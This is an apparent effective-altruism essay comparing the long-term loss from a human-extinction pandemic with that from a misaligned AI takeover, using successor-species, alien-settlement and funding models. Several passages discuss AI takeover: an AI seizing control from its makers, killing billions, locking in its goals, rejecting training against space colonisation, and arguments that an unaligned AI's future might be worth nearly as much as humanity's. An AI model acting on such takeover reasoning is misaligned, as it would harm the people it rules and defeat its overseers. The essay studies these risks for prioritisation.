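If r differs between the two catastrophes, k no longer cancels completely. Harling put the chance of re-evolution at 30% after the pathogen and 5% after the asteroid. The asteroid is then the greater loss for any k above zero, so Harling was right that k does not change the order. The reader pointed out that k does change the size of the gap, and Harling agreed. Alice would think the asteroid about 36% worse than the pathogen, and Bob would think it only about 3% worse.

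An AI takeover leaves no room for a new species, so k affects only the loss from the pandemic. It can therefore change which loss is larger, as well as the size of the difference. Suppose the AI's future would be half as good as a human one. Alice and Bob would then both put the loss from the takeover at 0.5, but Alice would put the loss from the pandemic at 0.18 and Bob would put it at 0.83. If the two catastrophes are equally likely and equally easy to prevent, Alice should work on preventing the takeover and Bob on preventing the pandemic.

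Harling's assumption that k is the same after every catastrophe is also doubtful. A virus that killed only humans would leave chimpanzees, which live in groups, form friendships and share most of our evolutionary history. Mirror life might leave nothing cleverer than an octopus, and most octopuses live alone. We can't calculate how much this matters, but the descendants of chimpanzees would probably be more like us than the descendants of octopuses. If so, the catastrophes with the lowest r probably have the lowest k too.

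### Would another species care about the same things?

Part of the disagreement between Alice and Bob may be about what morality is. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, as with arithmetic. If they are right, and careful thinkers tend to discover these truths, the lizards might discover them too, and k could be close to 1. If values come only from a species' biology and history, the lizards could think just as carefully and reach different moral conclusions. Even if moral realism is true, k might be low, because a species could know what was right and not do it, just as many people eat meat despite thinking it is wrong.

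Evolution gives another reason to expect some agreement. One commenter on Harling's post thought that the descendants of cats would want power and sex and would love their children, as all mammals do. The commenter also suggested that an advanced civilisation of another species might resemble ours more than ours resembles ancient Egypt, because it would understand the world about as well as we do.

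For a longtermist who counts happy lives, it doesn't matter if a successor's young are kittens rather than human children. But an animal can love its own young and be cruel to others', as male lions are when they kill their rivals' cubs. The value of a civilisation that settled space would depend heavily on how it treated strangers and creatures too weak to defend themselves.

Humans' treatment of animals does not set a very high standard for a successor. Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, in conditions that probably make their lives not worth living. They expect people to treat animals better in future, but a successor species might also improve.

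Brauner and Grosse-Holz also give a formula that shows how quickly k can fall. They divide a future into the good and the bad it contains, and assume a new species would produce a worse ratio of good to bad than humans. They also assume it would produce less of both, because much of what it made would seem neither good nor bad to us.

Suppose a human future contained 80 units of good and 20 of bad, for a net value of 60. If the new species produced half as many units in total, and two units of good for each unit of bad instead of four, its future would contain about 33 units of good and 17 of bad. Its net value would be about 17, or 28% of the human value, even though the total and the ratio of good to bad were each only halved. At a ratio of one to one, the net value would be zero, and at lower ratios the new species' future would be worse than an empty universe.

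Someone who expects the human future to contain more bad than good should therefore expect a new species to do even worse. For this person, the chance of a successor makes human extinction in a pandemic a worse outcome, because the universe might not stay empty afterwards.

The danger that the new species would lose control of its own AI might not lower k. If the species were as likely as we are to avoid this, and a future controlled by AI were worth nothing, the danger would reduce its prospects and ours by the same proportion. k would then be the value of its future without a takeover, compared with a good human one. A species better than us at cooperating might be more likely to avoid a takeover. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention intelligent ants as a possible example, though they doubt that anyone can judge this reliably. If the ants had a 95% chance of avoiding a takeover and we had 80%,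 k would be about 0.83 even if their future without a takeover were only 70% as good as ours.

Bob's 10% seems too low for the descendants of chimpanzees. They would probably have families and friendships, and they would have to cooperate in large numbers to build rockets. But Alice's 100% is right only if they would be as kind to strangers as humans will be, and nobody has much evidence about how kind either would be.

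### What would an AI do with the universe?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect an AI with goals its makers did not intend to be mostly indifferent to what we value. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips, for example, would neither value nor oppose happy lives. From our point of view, the future it created might be worth about zero. It could be worth less than zero if the AI created huge numbers of digital minds to do its work and did not care whether they suffered.

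In his 2018 essay, Christiano allowed that some AIs might do much better than this. He feared people would confuse whether an AI's welfare matters with whether we should be happy with what it would do if it controlled the stars. Even if we should not mistreat an AI, that is no reason to give it such control.

Optimists often think of such an AI as humanity's child, but Christiano thought it would be just as accurate to compare it to a company. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe pursuing something like profit, and it is not at all clear that this would be worth anything. He also worried that developers could make an AI seem sympathetic whether or not it deserved sympathy.

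Christiano guessed that an AI flourishing on its own terms might recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to give it the right goals. He said that more thought could lower this to zero or raise it above 90%. When he spoke to Wiblin a year later, his guess for an AI's future was about half, so neither figure is very reliable.

Matthew Barnett, who has worked on AI forecasting, puts the value much higher. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he takes the view of a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of happiness or satisfied desires, no matter which species has them. Barnett thinks advanced AIs may well be conscious and may enjoy getting what they want, even if what they want seems pointless to us. He doesn't see a person's desire for a luxury watch as much nobler than an AI's desire for a paperclip.

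Barnett also doubts that humans would do especially well by this standard. Few people are utilitarians, and most spend their money on themselves and their families. Many would keep nature as it is even if wild animals suffer there. He expects future humans mainly to consume things, and AIs to do much the same. The number of conscious minds in either future might then depend on whether conscious workers were cheaper than unconscious ones. He concludes that, for a total utilitarian, giving AIs human preferences could be roughly neutral. He still thinks it would be terrible if an AI killed everyone alive.

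Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research disagreed with Barnett about where most of the value would come from. Greenblatt did not expect most future beings to exist because of economic production. He thought rich people would be more likely to bid things like land on Earth up to astronomical prices than to compete for computing power. He expected them to become more altruistic if they thought hard about what to do with their wealth. He conceded that none of his points made a clear and strong case that an AI's future would be worth less.

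If Greenblatt is right about the land, selfish people would have little use for distant galaxies, so altruists could fill them with good lives. Someone who sets out to create happiness should produce far more of it than someone who produces it by accident. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that even a human body uses only a tiny part of its energy for its best experiences.

Much of the future's value could depend on a few altruists. Suppose, using invented numbers, that resources produce 100 times as much value when someone uses them to create good lives as when the value is a by-product of something else. If humans used 5% of their resources this way and the AI used none, the AI's future would be worth about 17% of the human one. If the AI used 1%, its future would be worth about a third as much. If the AI also used 5%, the two futures would be equally good. Barnett is right that most humans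 are not utilitarians, but this does not show that u is close to 1, which would require the AI to be about as altruistic as humanity is.

### If lizards, why not AIs?

People who would welcome the lizards tend to think the lizards would be conscious, have aims of their own and enjoy achieving them. All of this might also be true of an AI. The AI would also have learned from our books, songs and arguments, while the lizards would know us only from fossils. Anyone who puts a high value on the lizards' future and none on the AI's has to explain the difference.

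Caring more about humans is a reason to discount both the lizards and the AI, so it can't justify preferring the lizards. Someone who cares above all about human culture might even prefer the AI, because it would at least have been trained on human literature.

A better answer is that the AI might not be conscious. Lizard brains are made of the same kinds of cells as ours, so lizards' intelligent descendants would very probably be conscious. Barnett replies that consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, which suggests it is not a rare accident. Many theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information rather than by what the mind is made of.

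Some philosophers think an AI could matter morally without consciousness if it made its own choices. Qureshi and Wiblin report that the philosopher Andreas Mogensen suspects that making choices might itself require consciousness, because experience may be what justifies a thinker's beliefs. Mogensen is unsure, and nearly everyone else is too. This uncertainty lowers u but doesn't make it zero. If an AI had a 50% chance of being conscious, and its own experiences were all that mattered, u would be half of what it would be if the AI were certainly conscious. An unconscious AI could also create conscious beings, though it might have no reason to.

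The lizards would also have come to power innocently, inheriting a planet that humans had left empty, whereas the AI would have seized control from the people who made it and might have killed billions of them. An AI that cared about others would be less likely to do this, so a takeover is evidence that the AI would use its power badly. I think this is the best reason to value its future less. It isn't conclusive, because human societies have also conquered and enslaved people and later become much kinder. But an AI that had taken over might protect its goals from change in a way that no human society could.

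Christiano's essay also gives an answer based on the golden rule. He would want another civilisation to help us if our positions were reversed, and he found this argument most compelling for beings that came into existence as we did. He thought creatures that evolved inside a simulated Earth could be good successors, though he considered simulating their evolution a hopelessly impractical way to build an AI. The argument would also apply to lizards that evolved on the real Earth, but not to an ordinary AI, which developers train to do useful work.

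Christiano wrote before today's language models existed. Barnett replies that an AI trained largely on human writing will pick up human ideas about what is worth having, so its goals are unlikely to be as strange as making paperclips. He accepts that an AI could understand these ideas without sharing them.

The lizards might also disagree among themselves. If 5% of them were altruists, those altruists could trade with the rest and use whatever the others did not want. An AI made of identical copies would have one set of goals, so if one copy did not value happy lives, none would. On average, a 5% chance that the whole AI is altruistic is worth as much as a certain 5% share of altruists, so the lizards have an advantage only if the selfish majority leaves the altruists more than 5% of the universe. That could happen if most lizards were content with the land on Earth.

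These answers justify valuing the AI's future less, but it is hard to see how they could justify valuing it at exactly zero.

### Which values keep the argument alive?

If the AI's future and the new species' future would be equally good, the takeover would make such a future certain, because the AI would already be there, while the pandemic would leave only a chance of one. The possibility of a successor species would then no longer be a reason to think that the takeover leaves less behind than the pandemic.

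The takeover might still be the greater loss, because the pandemic would destroy a future that was at risk from AI. If humans have an 80% chance of avoiding a takeover, the table shows how large k must be for the takeover to be worse.

| Value of the AI's future (u) | k needed if r is 0.6 | k needed if r is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any k above 0 | Any k above 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
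| 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | More than 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | More than 1 | More than 1 |

If u is 0.25, Alice would rank the takeover as worse, while Bob would rank the pandemic as slightly worse. If u is 0.9, even Alice would rank the pandemic as worse. A k above 1 would mean that the new species had better prospects than humanity has now, as the ants might.

k and u probably rise and fall together. If every careful thinker discovers the same moral truths, both may be close to 1. A takeover would then cost the long-run future almost nothing, and a pandemic that killed everyone would be worse. If good values depend on being human, both may be close to zero. The takeover would be worse, but it would have been worse anyway, and the chance of a successor would hardly matter.

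The chance of a successor matters most to someone who thinks that social animals tend to develop similar values and that AIs do not. With k at 0.8, u at 0.1 and r at 0.8, the takeover is about three times as bad as the pandemic. Without a successor, the takeover would be only 1.1 times as bad as the pandemic.

Someone unsure which of these views is right could give each a one-third chance. Suppose k and u are both 1 on the first view, and k is 0.1 and u is 0 on the second. The average loss is then about 0.41 from the pandemic and 0.63 from the takeover. If no successor could evolve, the pandemic would be the greater loss, averaging 0.87. These averages assume that a good human future is worth the same on all three views, which philosophers dispute.

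## What do alien civilisations add to the comparison?

A pandemic might kill everyone and leave no animal able to take our place. Aliens could still eventually settle the stars around Earth. If an AI took over Earth instead, it would probably claim those stars long before any aliens arrived.

The forum post *Alien colonization of Earth's impact* compares the two cases by supposing that there is one advanced civilisation for every hundred galaxies. An AI from Earth might turn the hundred galaxies around us into paperclips, whereas after a pandemic aliens could settle them and do something worthwhile there. The post argues that aliens would probably share some human values, such as fun and learning, because these helped our ancestors survive and might have helped theirs. A reader objected that many AI catastrophes might not keep aliens out, and was wary of being more than 90% sure of anything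 about the world after one.

### Adding aliens to the formula

Let a be the value that aliens would make of our region of space if nothing from Earth ever claimed it, on the scale where a good human future counts as 1. It has to allow for the chance that they never come. Aliens get the region only if no new species evolves here, which has a probability of 1 − r, so:

*loss from the pandemic = V(1 − rk) − (1 − r)a*

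The loss from a takeover is still 1 − u, because the AI gets there first.

In the first worked example, the pandemic lost 0.32. If a is 0.4, aliens recover 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and the loss falls to 0.24. The takeover still loses 1, so it becomes 4.2 times as bad as the pandemic rather than 3.1 times.

Aliens make more difference when a new species is unlikely to evolve. If there is no chance of re-evolution, counting aliens lowers the pandemic's loss from 0.80 to 0.40. Mirror bacteria could kill every animal that might have replaced us, but they would not stop aliens from travelling through space. For mirror life, with r at 0.1, counting aliens lowers the loss from 0.74 to 0.38, which makes a takeover 2.6 times as bad instead of 1.35 times.

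If aliens would do as well as a new species from Earth, so that a equals kV, then r drops out of the formula and the loss is V(1 − k). Someone who believed this could ignore the debate about chimpanzees, because it wouldn't matter which successor took over.

If a is 0.9 and there is no chance of re-evolution, the formula has the uncomfortable implication that human extinction would be a small gain for the far future, because the aliens would be a safer bet than humans with a 20% chance of losing everything to an AI. Billions of people would still have died. But aliens would have had to survive the invention of AI too, and some of the visitors might be machines that had overthrown their makers. So a can exceed V only if aliens are very likely to come and are better than us at controlling AI or at using the future.

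### How near are they?

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, start from the puzzle of why our civilisation seems to have arisen so early. Most stars will outlast the sun, some by a factor of about two thousand. If intelligence requires several hard steps, planets with more time are far more likely to produce it. With six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Most civilisations should therefore arise in the distant future, around small, long-lived stars.

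Their explanation is that civilisations like ours have a deadline for appearing. Some civilisations, which they call "grabby", spread very fast and prevent new ones from arising in the space they take. If grabby civilisations will soon have filled the universe, a species that sees no others must have evolved early.

The model has only three parameters. Hanson and colleagues estimate the first from the number of hard steps in Earth's history. They estimate the second, how often grabby civilisations arise, by assuming that our date is a typical time for one to begin. They infer the third, the speed of expansion, from the fact that we see no aliens. A slow civilisation would be visible for a very long time before it reached us, while a fast one would arrive soon after its light, so speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit the evidence badly.

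On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet a grabby civilisation in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

That estimate of the wait assumes that our descendants are travelling too. If they weren't, the aliens would have to cover the whole distance, which takes about twice as long in the model, so they would arrive in roughly 400 million to 4 billion years. The chimpanzees' descendants would usually have had several hundred million years to themselves by then, so the formula above includes aliens only when re-evolution fails.

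The timing argument depends on small stars being suitable for life. Their planets may be exposed to violent flares, or always keep the same side facing the star. If advanced life cannot arise there, we are not especially early and there is little need for a deadline. Hanson and colleagues reply that these objections assume life must follow a path like Earth's, and that ocean worlds, for example, would escape most of the problems.

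The researcher Tristan Cook later built a larger model and got opposite answers from different rules for reasoning about our own existence. The self-indication assumption, which favours theories with more observers, makes it almost certain that there are expanding aliens within our future reach. Cook was about 85% confident that there are no such aliens under a rival rule, which treats us as a random pick from the observers who actually exist. That figure depends heavily on the same question about small stars.

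*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) points to another difficulty. Astronomers usually assume that the universe is much the same everywhere on the largest scales, but in Hanson's picture we live in an empty patch of a universe that is already half full. Astronomers can test this by searching distant galaxies for signs of engineering. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), a survey for galaxies glowing with waste heat found none that a civilisation had obviously taken over. The same paper argues that machines might spread without producing much heat, so we could have missed them. Such aliens might be slower and nearer than Hanson and colleagues estimate, but the wait would be about the same, since halving the speed in their model also halves the distances.

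The AI safety researcher Nate Soares makes a simpler argument from timing in his 2022 essay *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*. Intelligent life could perhaps have evolved on Earth 100 million years sooner, in the age of the dinosaurs. If civilisations were common within 100 million light-years, one with that head start would have reached us by now. Soares concludes that the nearest aliens are probably more than 100 million light-years away. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, gives typical distances of around a billion light-years for civilisations that spread between galaxies.

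Even on Soares's estimate, humanity's choices about AI will determine what happens to the stars within roughly 250 million light-years. But if nothing from Earth claimed those stars, aliens might eventually reach them.

### What are the chances that nobody comes?

The forum commenter who gave a 20% chance that intelligent life would not re-evolve on Earth thought that aliens lowered the chance that nobody would ever use our region of space by "perhaps a factor of 2", to 10%. If aliens have a 50% chance of coming and would do 80% as well as a good human future, a is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, the value in the example above. The commenter moderately preferred humans to either replacement, so extinction would lose everything in 10% of cases and some value in the other 90%.

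The philosophers MacAskill and Ord have disagreed much more widely. In a 2023 exchange quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, MacAskill said one could reasonably put both re-evolution and alien settlement at 90%, and think the aliens' civilisation as valuable as ours. The chance that the region stays empty would then be only 1%. Ord answered that we are more likely than not to be alone in the part of the universe we can affect. If Ord is right, a is below one half however good the aliens are.

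### The Riché model

*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* is the first in a 2025 series of posts by Maxime Riché, who worked out what aliens would mean for longtermists' priorities. The series rests on two hypotheses about spacefaring civilisations, meaning those that settle other star systems:

- The Civ-Saturation Hypothesis is that others would eventually take most of the resources humanity could have used. Riché's best guess is 84% of them.
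- The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis is that these civilisations would create about as much value from each unit of resources as ours would. Riché uses 90%.

Multiplying the two gives about 75%, so if humanity never spread into space, only about a quarter of the expected value of spreading would be lost.

Let S be the chance that humanity creates a spacefaring civilisation, counting one run by an AI that escaped its makers' control. Let A|S be the chance that this civilisation has good goals, given that it exists. The model gives it a value of 1 if its goals are good and 0 if they are not. If nothing from Earth spreads, aliens produce C, which is 75% of A|S. The expected value of the future is then:

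*U = S·A|S + (1 − S)·C*

Preventing extinction replaces a future worth C with an average human future, worth A|S, so each point of probability is worth A|S − C. Aligning AI (giving it the goals its makers intend) replaces a worthless spacefaring civilisation with a good one, so each point is worth 1.

In Riché's optimistic case, AI has a 50% chance of being aligned. An aligned AI always leads to a spacefaring civilisation, and an unaligned one does so half the time. The chance of a spacefaring civilisation, S, is therefore 0.75, and the chance that such a civilisation is aligned, A|S, is 0.67. Without aliens, reducing extinction risk by a point is worth 0.67. With them, C is 0.5 and the value drops to 0.17. The pandemic formula above gives the same result with r and u at zero, V at 0.67 and a at 0.5. Raising the chance of alignment by a point is then worth six times as much as reducing extinction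 risk by a point, up from 1.5 times without aliens.

Riché then multiplies each value by p(1 − p), where p is the probability being shifted, because it is usually easier to move a chance from 50% to 51% than from 98% to 99%. In the pessimistic case, the chance of alignment is only 1%.

| Kind of work | Optimistic, no aliens | Optimistic, with aliens | Pessimistic, no aliens | Pessimistic, with aliens |
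|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction, for example by biosecurity | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Aligning the civilisation that humanity creates | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Equal effort on both | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Keeping a misaligned AI from spreading | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.004 |

In the optimistic case, the value of biosecurity falls from 0.12 to 0.03, while that of alignment stays at 0.22. The fall to a quarter follows from the 75%, but the starting value of 0.12 is probably much too high. It assumes a 25% chance that nothing from Earth ever spreads. Riché's reasons for such a high chance are about AIs that destroy humanity and then fail to settle space, which biosecurity can do little to prevent. If biosecurity could change only a 1% risk of extinction by pandemic, its value would be below 0.01 even without aliens.

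### Should we count our copies?

The 84% figure depends on a dispute in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Causal decision theorists count only what a choice causes, while evidential decision theorists also count what the choice indicates about other events, including what people who reason the same way will do.

If the universe is large enough, it contains exact copies of you, who will make whatever choice you make. Up to a point, universes with more civilisations contain more of these copies. An evidential decision theorist who doesn't know whether aliens are common should therefore give extra weight to the possibility that they are, because a choice has larger effects when more copies make it. The 84% includes this extra weight, so it is higher than the ordinary probability that aliens will come and is a guide to what to bet on when making decisions.

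Riché took the 84% from Cook's model and a more cautious 64% from earlier work by Lukas Finnveden. The table shows how much the copies matter in the optimistic case, with similarity kept at 90% and no adjustment for difficulty.

| Whose choices count | Source of the estimate | Share of our resources others would take | Value of alignment relative to preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only our own | Finnveden | Probably under 1% | 1.5 |
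| Only our own | Cook | Probably under 50% | Under 2.7 |
| Ours and our exact copies' | Finnveden | 64% | 3.5 |
| Ours and our exact copies' | Cook | 84% | 6.1 |

Riché argues that someone undecided between the two theories should mostly follow the evidential one, because far more is at stake if it is right. By that reasoning, we should follow any theory that implies enough copies, however unlikely the theory is. For people who reject this reasoning, only the upper rows apply, and there aliens change the ranking much less, perhaps hardly at all.

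Stars also burn out while the aliens are on their way, which Riché roughly estimates would cut the share from 84% to 79%.

### Would aliens do as well as we would?

The case for 90% similarity rests mainly on our ignorance of how human ancestry would affect a civilisation billions of years from now. Riché therefore starts by assuming that our civilisation is typical. A second argument in the series is that aliens who settle space may be less varied than aliens in general. They would probably have won a long succession of contests, between kinds of life, then species, then countries and companies, and each contest would have favoured particular traits.

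These are reasons to doubt that aliens would be very different from us, but they don't support 90% in particular. Riché calls it a guess and gives a range from 25% to 200%. At 25%, with the 84% unchanged, alignment would be worth 1.9 times as much as preventing extinction. At 200%, the aliens would do so much better than humans that preventing our extinction would be harmful.

The guess is also meant for impartial longtermists. A commenter on *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI* asked whether alignment could still mean giving an AI human values, and was told that the model is for people with that outlook. Under impartial longtermism, people who value something only because humans value it should also value what aliens care about. Many people would reject this, and for them both similarity and *a* are much lower.

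Soares is much less hopeful about aliens than Riché, despite expecting them to exist. Soares gives a random alien species that has kept control of its AI about a 46% chance of a future at least as good as filling space with fairly happy present-day human lives, and gives a misaligned AI a chance close to zero. But Soares thinks the best human future would be far better than that standard, and that switching from humans to aliens would lose most of the value, so it would be a mistake to set a to 0.46. If a were 0.01, the pandemic in the first worked example would still lose about 0.32.

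Riché also treats the AI less generously than the aliens. If ignorance about the distant future is a reason to value an unknown alien civilisation at 90% of ours, it is hard to see why a misaligned AI should be valued at zero. One commenter similarly asked whether letting such an AI loose would be much like letting another civilisation take over. Aliens may have more in common with us than the AI does because they evolved, and a takeover is itself evidence of bad values, but neither reason makes zero the obvious value. If the AI's future is worth 0.5, as Christiano guesses, and aliens still recover 75% of humanity's expected value, a takeover in the optimistic case would be 2.4 times as bad as extinction instead of six times.

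### Keeping a misaligned AI at home

Whether a worthless AI stays on Earth or spreads to other galaxies matters to the far future if aliens could otherwise have used those galaxies, but not if we are alone in the universe. In Riché's model, shifting a point of probability from an AI that spreads to one that stays on Earth is worth C. In the optimistic case, C is 0.5 before the adjustment for difficulty and 0.12 after it, which is four times the value of preventing extinction. In the first worked example, where a is 0.4, a takeover by an AI that never left Earth would lose 0.6 instead of 1.

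Riché suggests training early AI systems to prefer not to colonise space. Developers could remove this preference if they later made an AI that accepted correction. If they failed, the preference might survive in the AI that took over.

An AI that had rejected the rest of its training could easily reject this part too, and the plan would fail if even one copy expanded. The plan would also do nothing for the people the AI ruled or killed. It makes sense only if a is greater than u, because otherwise the AI would use the galaxies at least as well as the aliens would.

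### If evolution rarely succeeds, aliens are rare too

Aliens matter most to the comparison when a new species is unlikely to evolve here. But if hard steps make that unlikely, they should also make aliens rare, so r and a will often both be low.

The strength of this link depends on which step towards civilisation was hard. If it was the origin of life, aliens could be extremely rare even if chimpanzees had a good chance of producing a successor species, because Earth has already passed that step. If it was the step from apes to engineers, both aliens and a successor species are less likely, though not equally. Suppose only one in a thousand planets with apelike animals ever produces a civilisation. Earth would then be unlikely to produce another, but the universe has so many planets that aliens would still exist. They would be a thousand times rarer than if every such planet produced a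 civilisation, and on average about ten times further apart.

Expanding alien civilisations might also be rare because few civilisations spread, rather than because few evolve. In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021), Jay Olson and Toby Ord calculate how often expanding civilisations appear by multiplying how often civilisations like ours arise by the fraction that go on to spread. If that fraction is tiny, *a* is low, but humanity probably won't spread either, so both catastrophes would destroy less.

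Treating r and a as independent therefore overstates the gap between the two catastrophes. Suppose someone is evenly split between the view that intelligence evolves easily, with r at 0.9 and a at 0.5, and the view that it rarely evolves, with r at 0.1 and a at 0.04. With V and k as in the first worked example, the average loss from the pandemic is 0.46, and a takeover is 2.2 times as bad. Using the average values of r and a in the formula would instead make a takeover 2.7 times as bad.

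Mirror life is an exception. It would lower r by killing the animals that might have replaced us, and a low r for that reason is not evidence about how often intelligence evolves on other planets.

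## Should the difference change where money and people go?

Even if an AI takeover would lose three times as much as a pandemic that killed everyone, a donor might still do more good by giving to biosecurity, depending on how much an extra donation would lower each risk. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd explains that the best problems to work on are big, solvable and neglected. Many effective altruists choose causes this way, and they call solvability "tractability". Neglect matters because the first donors and recruits usually take the best opportunities.

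### Cancelling a threefold difference

In the first worked example, a takeover lost 1 and the pandemic lost 0.32. Suppose an extra $10 million for AI safety would cut the chance of a takeover by 0.01 percentage points. If the same money spent on biosecurity would cut the chance of an extinction-level pandemic by 0.03 points, the two donations would be almost equally good, because 0.01 × 1 is 0.01 and 0.03 × 0.32 is 0.0096. If it would cut the chance of a pandemic by 0.1 points, the biosecurity donation would be more than three times as good.

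Neglect alone could make a dollar spent on preventing engineered pandemics three times as effective as a dollar spent on AI safety. Suppose a 1% increase in either field's budget would remove the same amount of risk. If AI safety has three times as much money, its 1% increase costs three times as much, so each extra dollar removes a third as much risk.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led the study of evolutionary timing, chose his career partly for this reason. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled that nearly everyone at his institute in Oxford studied AI. Many people elsewhere worked on biosecurity, but very few thought about the worst cases. He went on to run the biosecurity programme at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of both causes. He estimated that fewer than 100 people worked full time on strategies that would cover those worst cases.

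Snyder-Beattie does not think AI is more than about ten times as important as biosecurity. Even if AI had a 30% chance of causing extinction and biology only 1 to 3%, he thinks biosecurity could make up the difference by being more tractable and more neglected. He did not mention the chance of a successor species in his answer. In the first worked example, that chance makes the loss from the pandemic 2.5 times smaller, which would widen a tenfold gap to 25-fold and make it much harder to close.

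He argues that the risk is tractable because some of the equipment is cheap. A good reusable respirator lasts six months in use and 20 years in storage, and might cost $10. Buying one for each of 30 million essential workers would cost about $300 million. His team believes that respirators, cleaner indoor air, early detection and faster medicines could together cut the risk by at least half. If a successor is as likely and as good as in the first example, halving a 2% risk would be worth as much as cutting the chance of a takeover by about a third of a percentage point.

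AI safety has nothing so simple to stockpile. But the people who estimated that the plan would halve the risk also designed it, and nobody has tried it in a catastrophe.

### Where the money goes now

In 2024, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) gave 4.0% of its money to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and 18.4% to work on risks from advanced AI, according to the labels in its grant database. Another 15.7% went to building the whole field of catastrophic risk, and perhaps half of that was for AI safety.

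Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives newer figures. The AI column covers technical safety, security and efforts to bring people into the field.

| Year | AI | Biosecurity | AI dollars per biosecurity dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 5.6 |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 5.4 |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million by September | About 6.7 |

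The last ratio compares a forecast for the whole year with about eight months of biosecurity grants, so it will probably fall. The organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2026), so AI received at most about 35% of that and biosecurity at most 6.5%.

Both budgets have grown at least fivefold in two years, and the split between them has barely changed. If the organisation had come to care less about pandemics because of the chance of a successor species, biosecurity's share would probably have fallen.

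No major funder or career adviser appears to have cited re-evolution as a reason for how it divides money or people between AI and biosecurity. Coefficient Giving says it is moving quickly because very capable AI may arrive within a few years. It also expects new donors, and wants organisations to be large enough to use their money well when they arrive. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* emphasises how large and how neglected a problem is, pointing out that future people cannot vote or buy anything. MacAskill did use re-evolution to argue that extinction matters less, but in a comment on a forum post rather than in a grant decision.

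### A survey of sixteen people

In the same comment, replying to Hutchinson, MacAskill reported a survey from the Existential Security Summit in February 2026. Respondents imagined a highly capable person who could work productively on anything, and ranked nine areas by how much each deserved that person. MacAskill combined the rankings by giving points for each place.

AI-enabled concentration of human power ranked first and misaligned, power-seeking AI second. AI's effects on how people reason and make decisions tied for third with how to govern the world once very capable AI exists. Biorisk ranked fifth, ahead of AI character, AI welfare, acausal trade (bargaining between parties who can never communicate) and space governance.

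Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not typical even of the summit. The ranking also doesn't include reasons. Someone might put biorisk fifth because they think chimpanzees could replace us, or because they think a pandemic is unlikely to cause extinction. The order of the top two suggests that neglect influenced the ranking, since MacAskill thinks effective altruists and AI safety researchers put 10 to 100 times as much effort into AI safety as into the problem of concentrated human power.

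People can't work productively on everything. An immunologist might take years to become useful in AI safety, and may have more to offer a field with a hundred specialists than one with thousands of applicants. Coefficient Giving finds that both AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to do them, and that its own growth is limited mainly by staff time. For someone choosing a career, being three times better at the work in one field offsets a threefold advantage in scale for the other, just as a threefold difference in neglect would.

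### What a successor would do to the budget

We can use rough numbers to see how far the chance of a successor should move a budget. Suppose that adding 1% to either field's budget would reduce the risk it addresses by the same fraction, say a thousandth of its current level. The best split makes the last dollar equally useful in both fields, so each budget should be proportional to the chance of the catastrophe multiplied by the loss if it happened.

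With Ord's 10% estimate for AI, and assuming that an AI's future would be worth nothing, the loss from the pandemic is 0.9 if no successor is possible and 0.36 if r is 0.8 and k is 0.75. The table shows what share of the combined budget biosecurity should get. In two rows, a 1% increase in the biosecurity budget reduces pandemic risk by three times the percentage that a 1% increase in the AI safety budget reduces AI risk.

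| Chance of an extinction-level pandemic | Effect of a 1% budget increase, compared with AI safety | Biosecurity's share, no successor | Biosecurity's share, likely successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | The same | 21% | 10% |
| 3% | Three times as large | 45% | 24% |
| 1% | The same | 8% | 3% |
| 1% | Three times as large | 21% | 10% |

Biosecurity received about 16% of what Coefficient Giving spent on the two causes in 2025. By the figures in the top row, that share is slightly too low if no successor is possible and too high if one is likely. So the chance of a successor could change how a real budget should be split by enough to be worth debating. But a threefold error in the estimate of the risk, or of how effective the spending is, would matter slightly more, and nobody knows either number to within a factor of three.

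The table also treats all of Ord's 3% as extinction risk, as the earlier sum did. It counts only one funder's money, leaves out spending by governments and AI companies, and gives no weight to the people who would die.

### The case for people alive now

Shulman and Thornley estimated what preventing catastrophes would be worth to Americans, using the method US agencies apply to road safety. They proposed measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that they expected to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assumed that with these measures, the chance of a disaster killing at least five billion people would fall by at least 0.1 percentage points.

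That would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. Valuing each at $7 million, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, gives $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit might come only at the end of the decade, Shulman and Thornley discounted it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of this would go to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley thought a reduction of 0.5 points was more realistic, in which case the benefits would be more than five times the cost.

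A government could justify the pandemic measures without even this calculation. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. The measures would cost less than that and would probably reduce the chance by more than 0.2 points.

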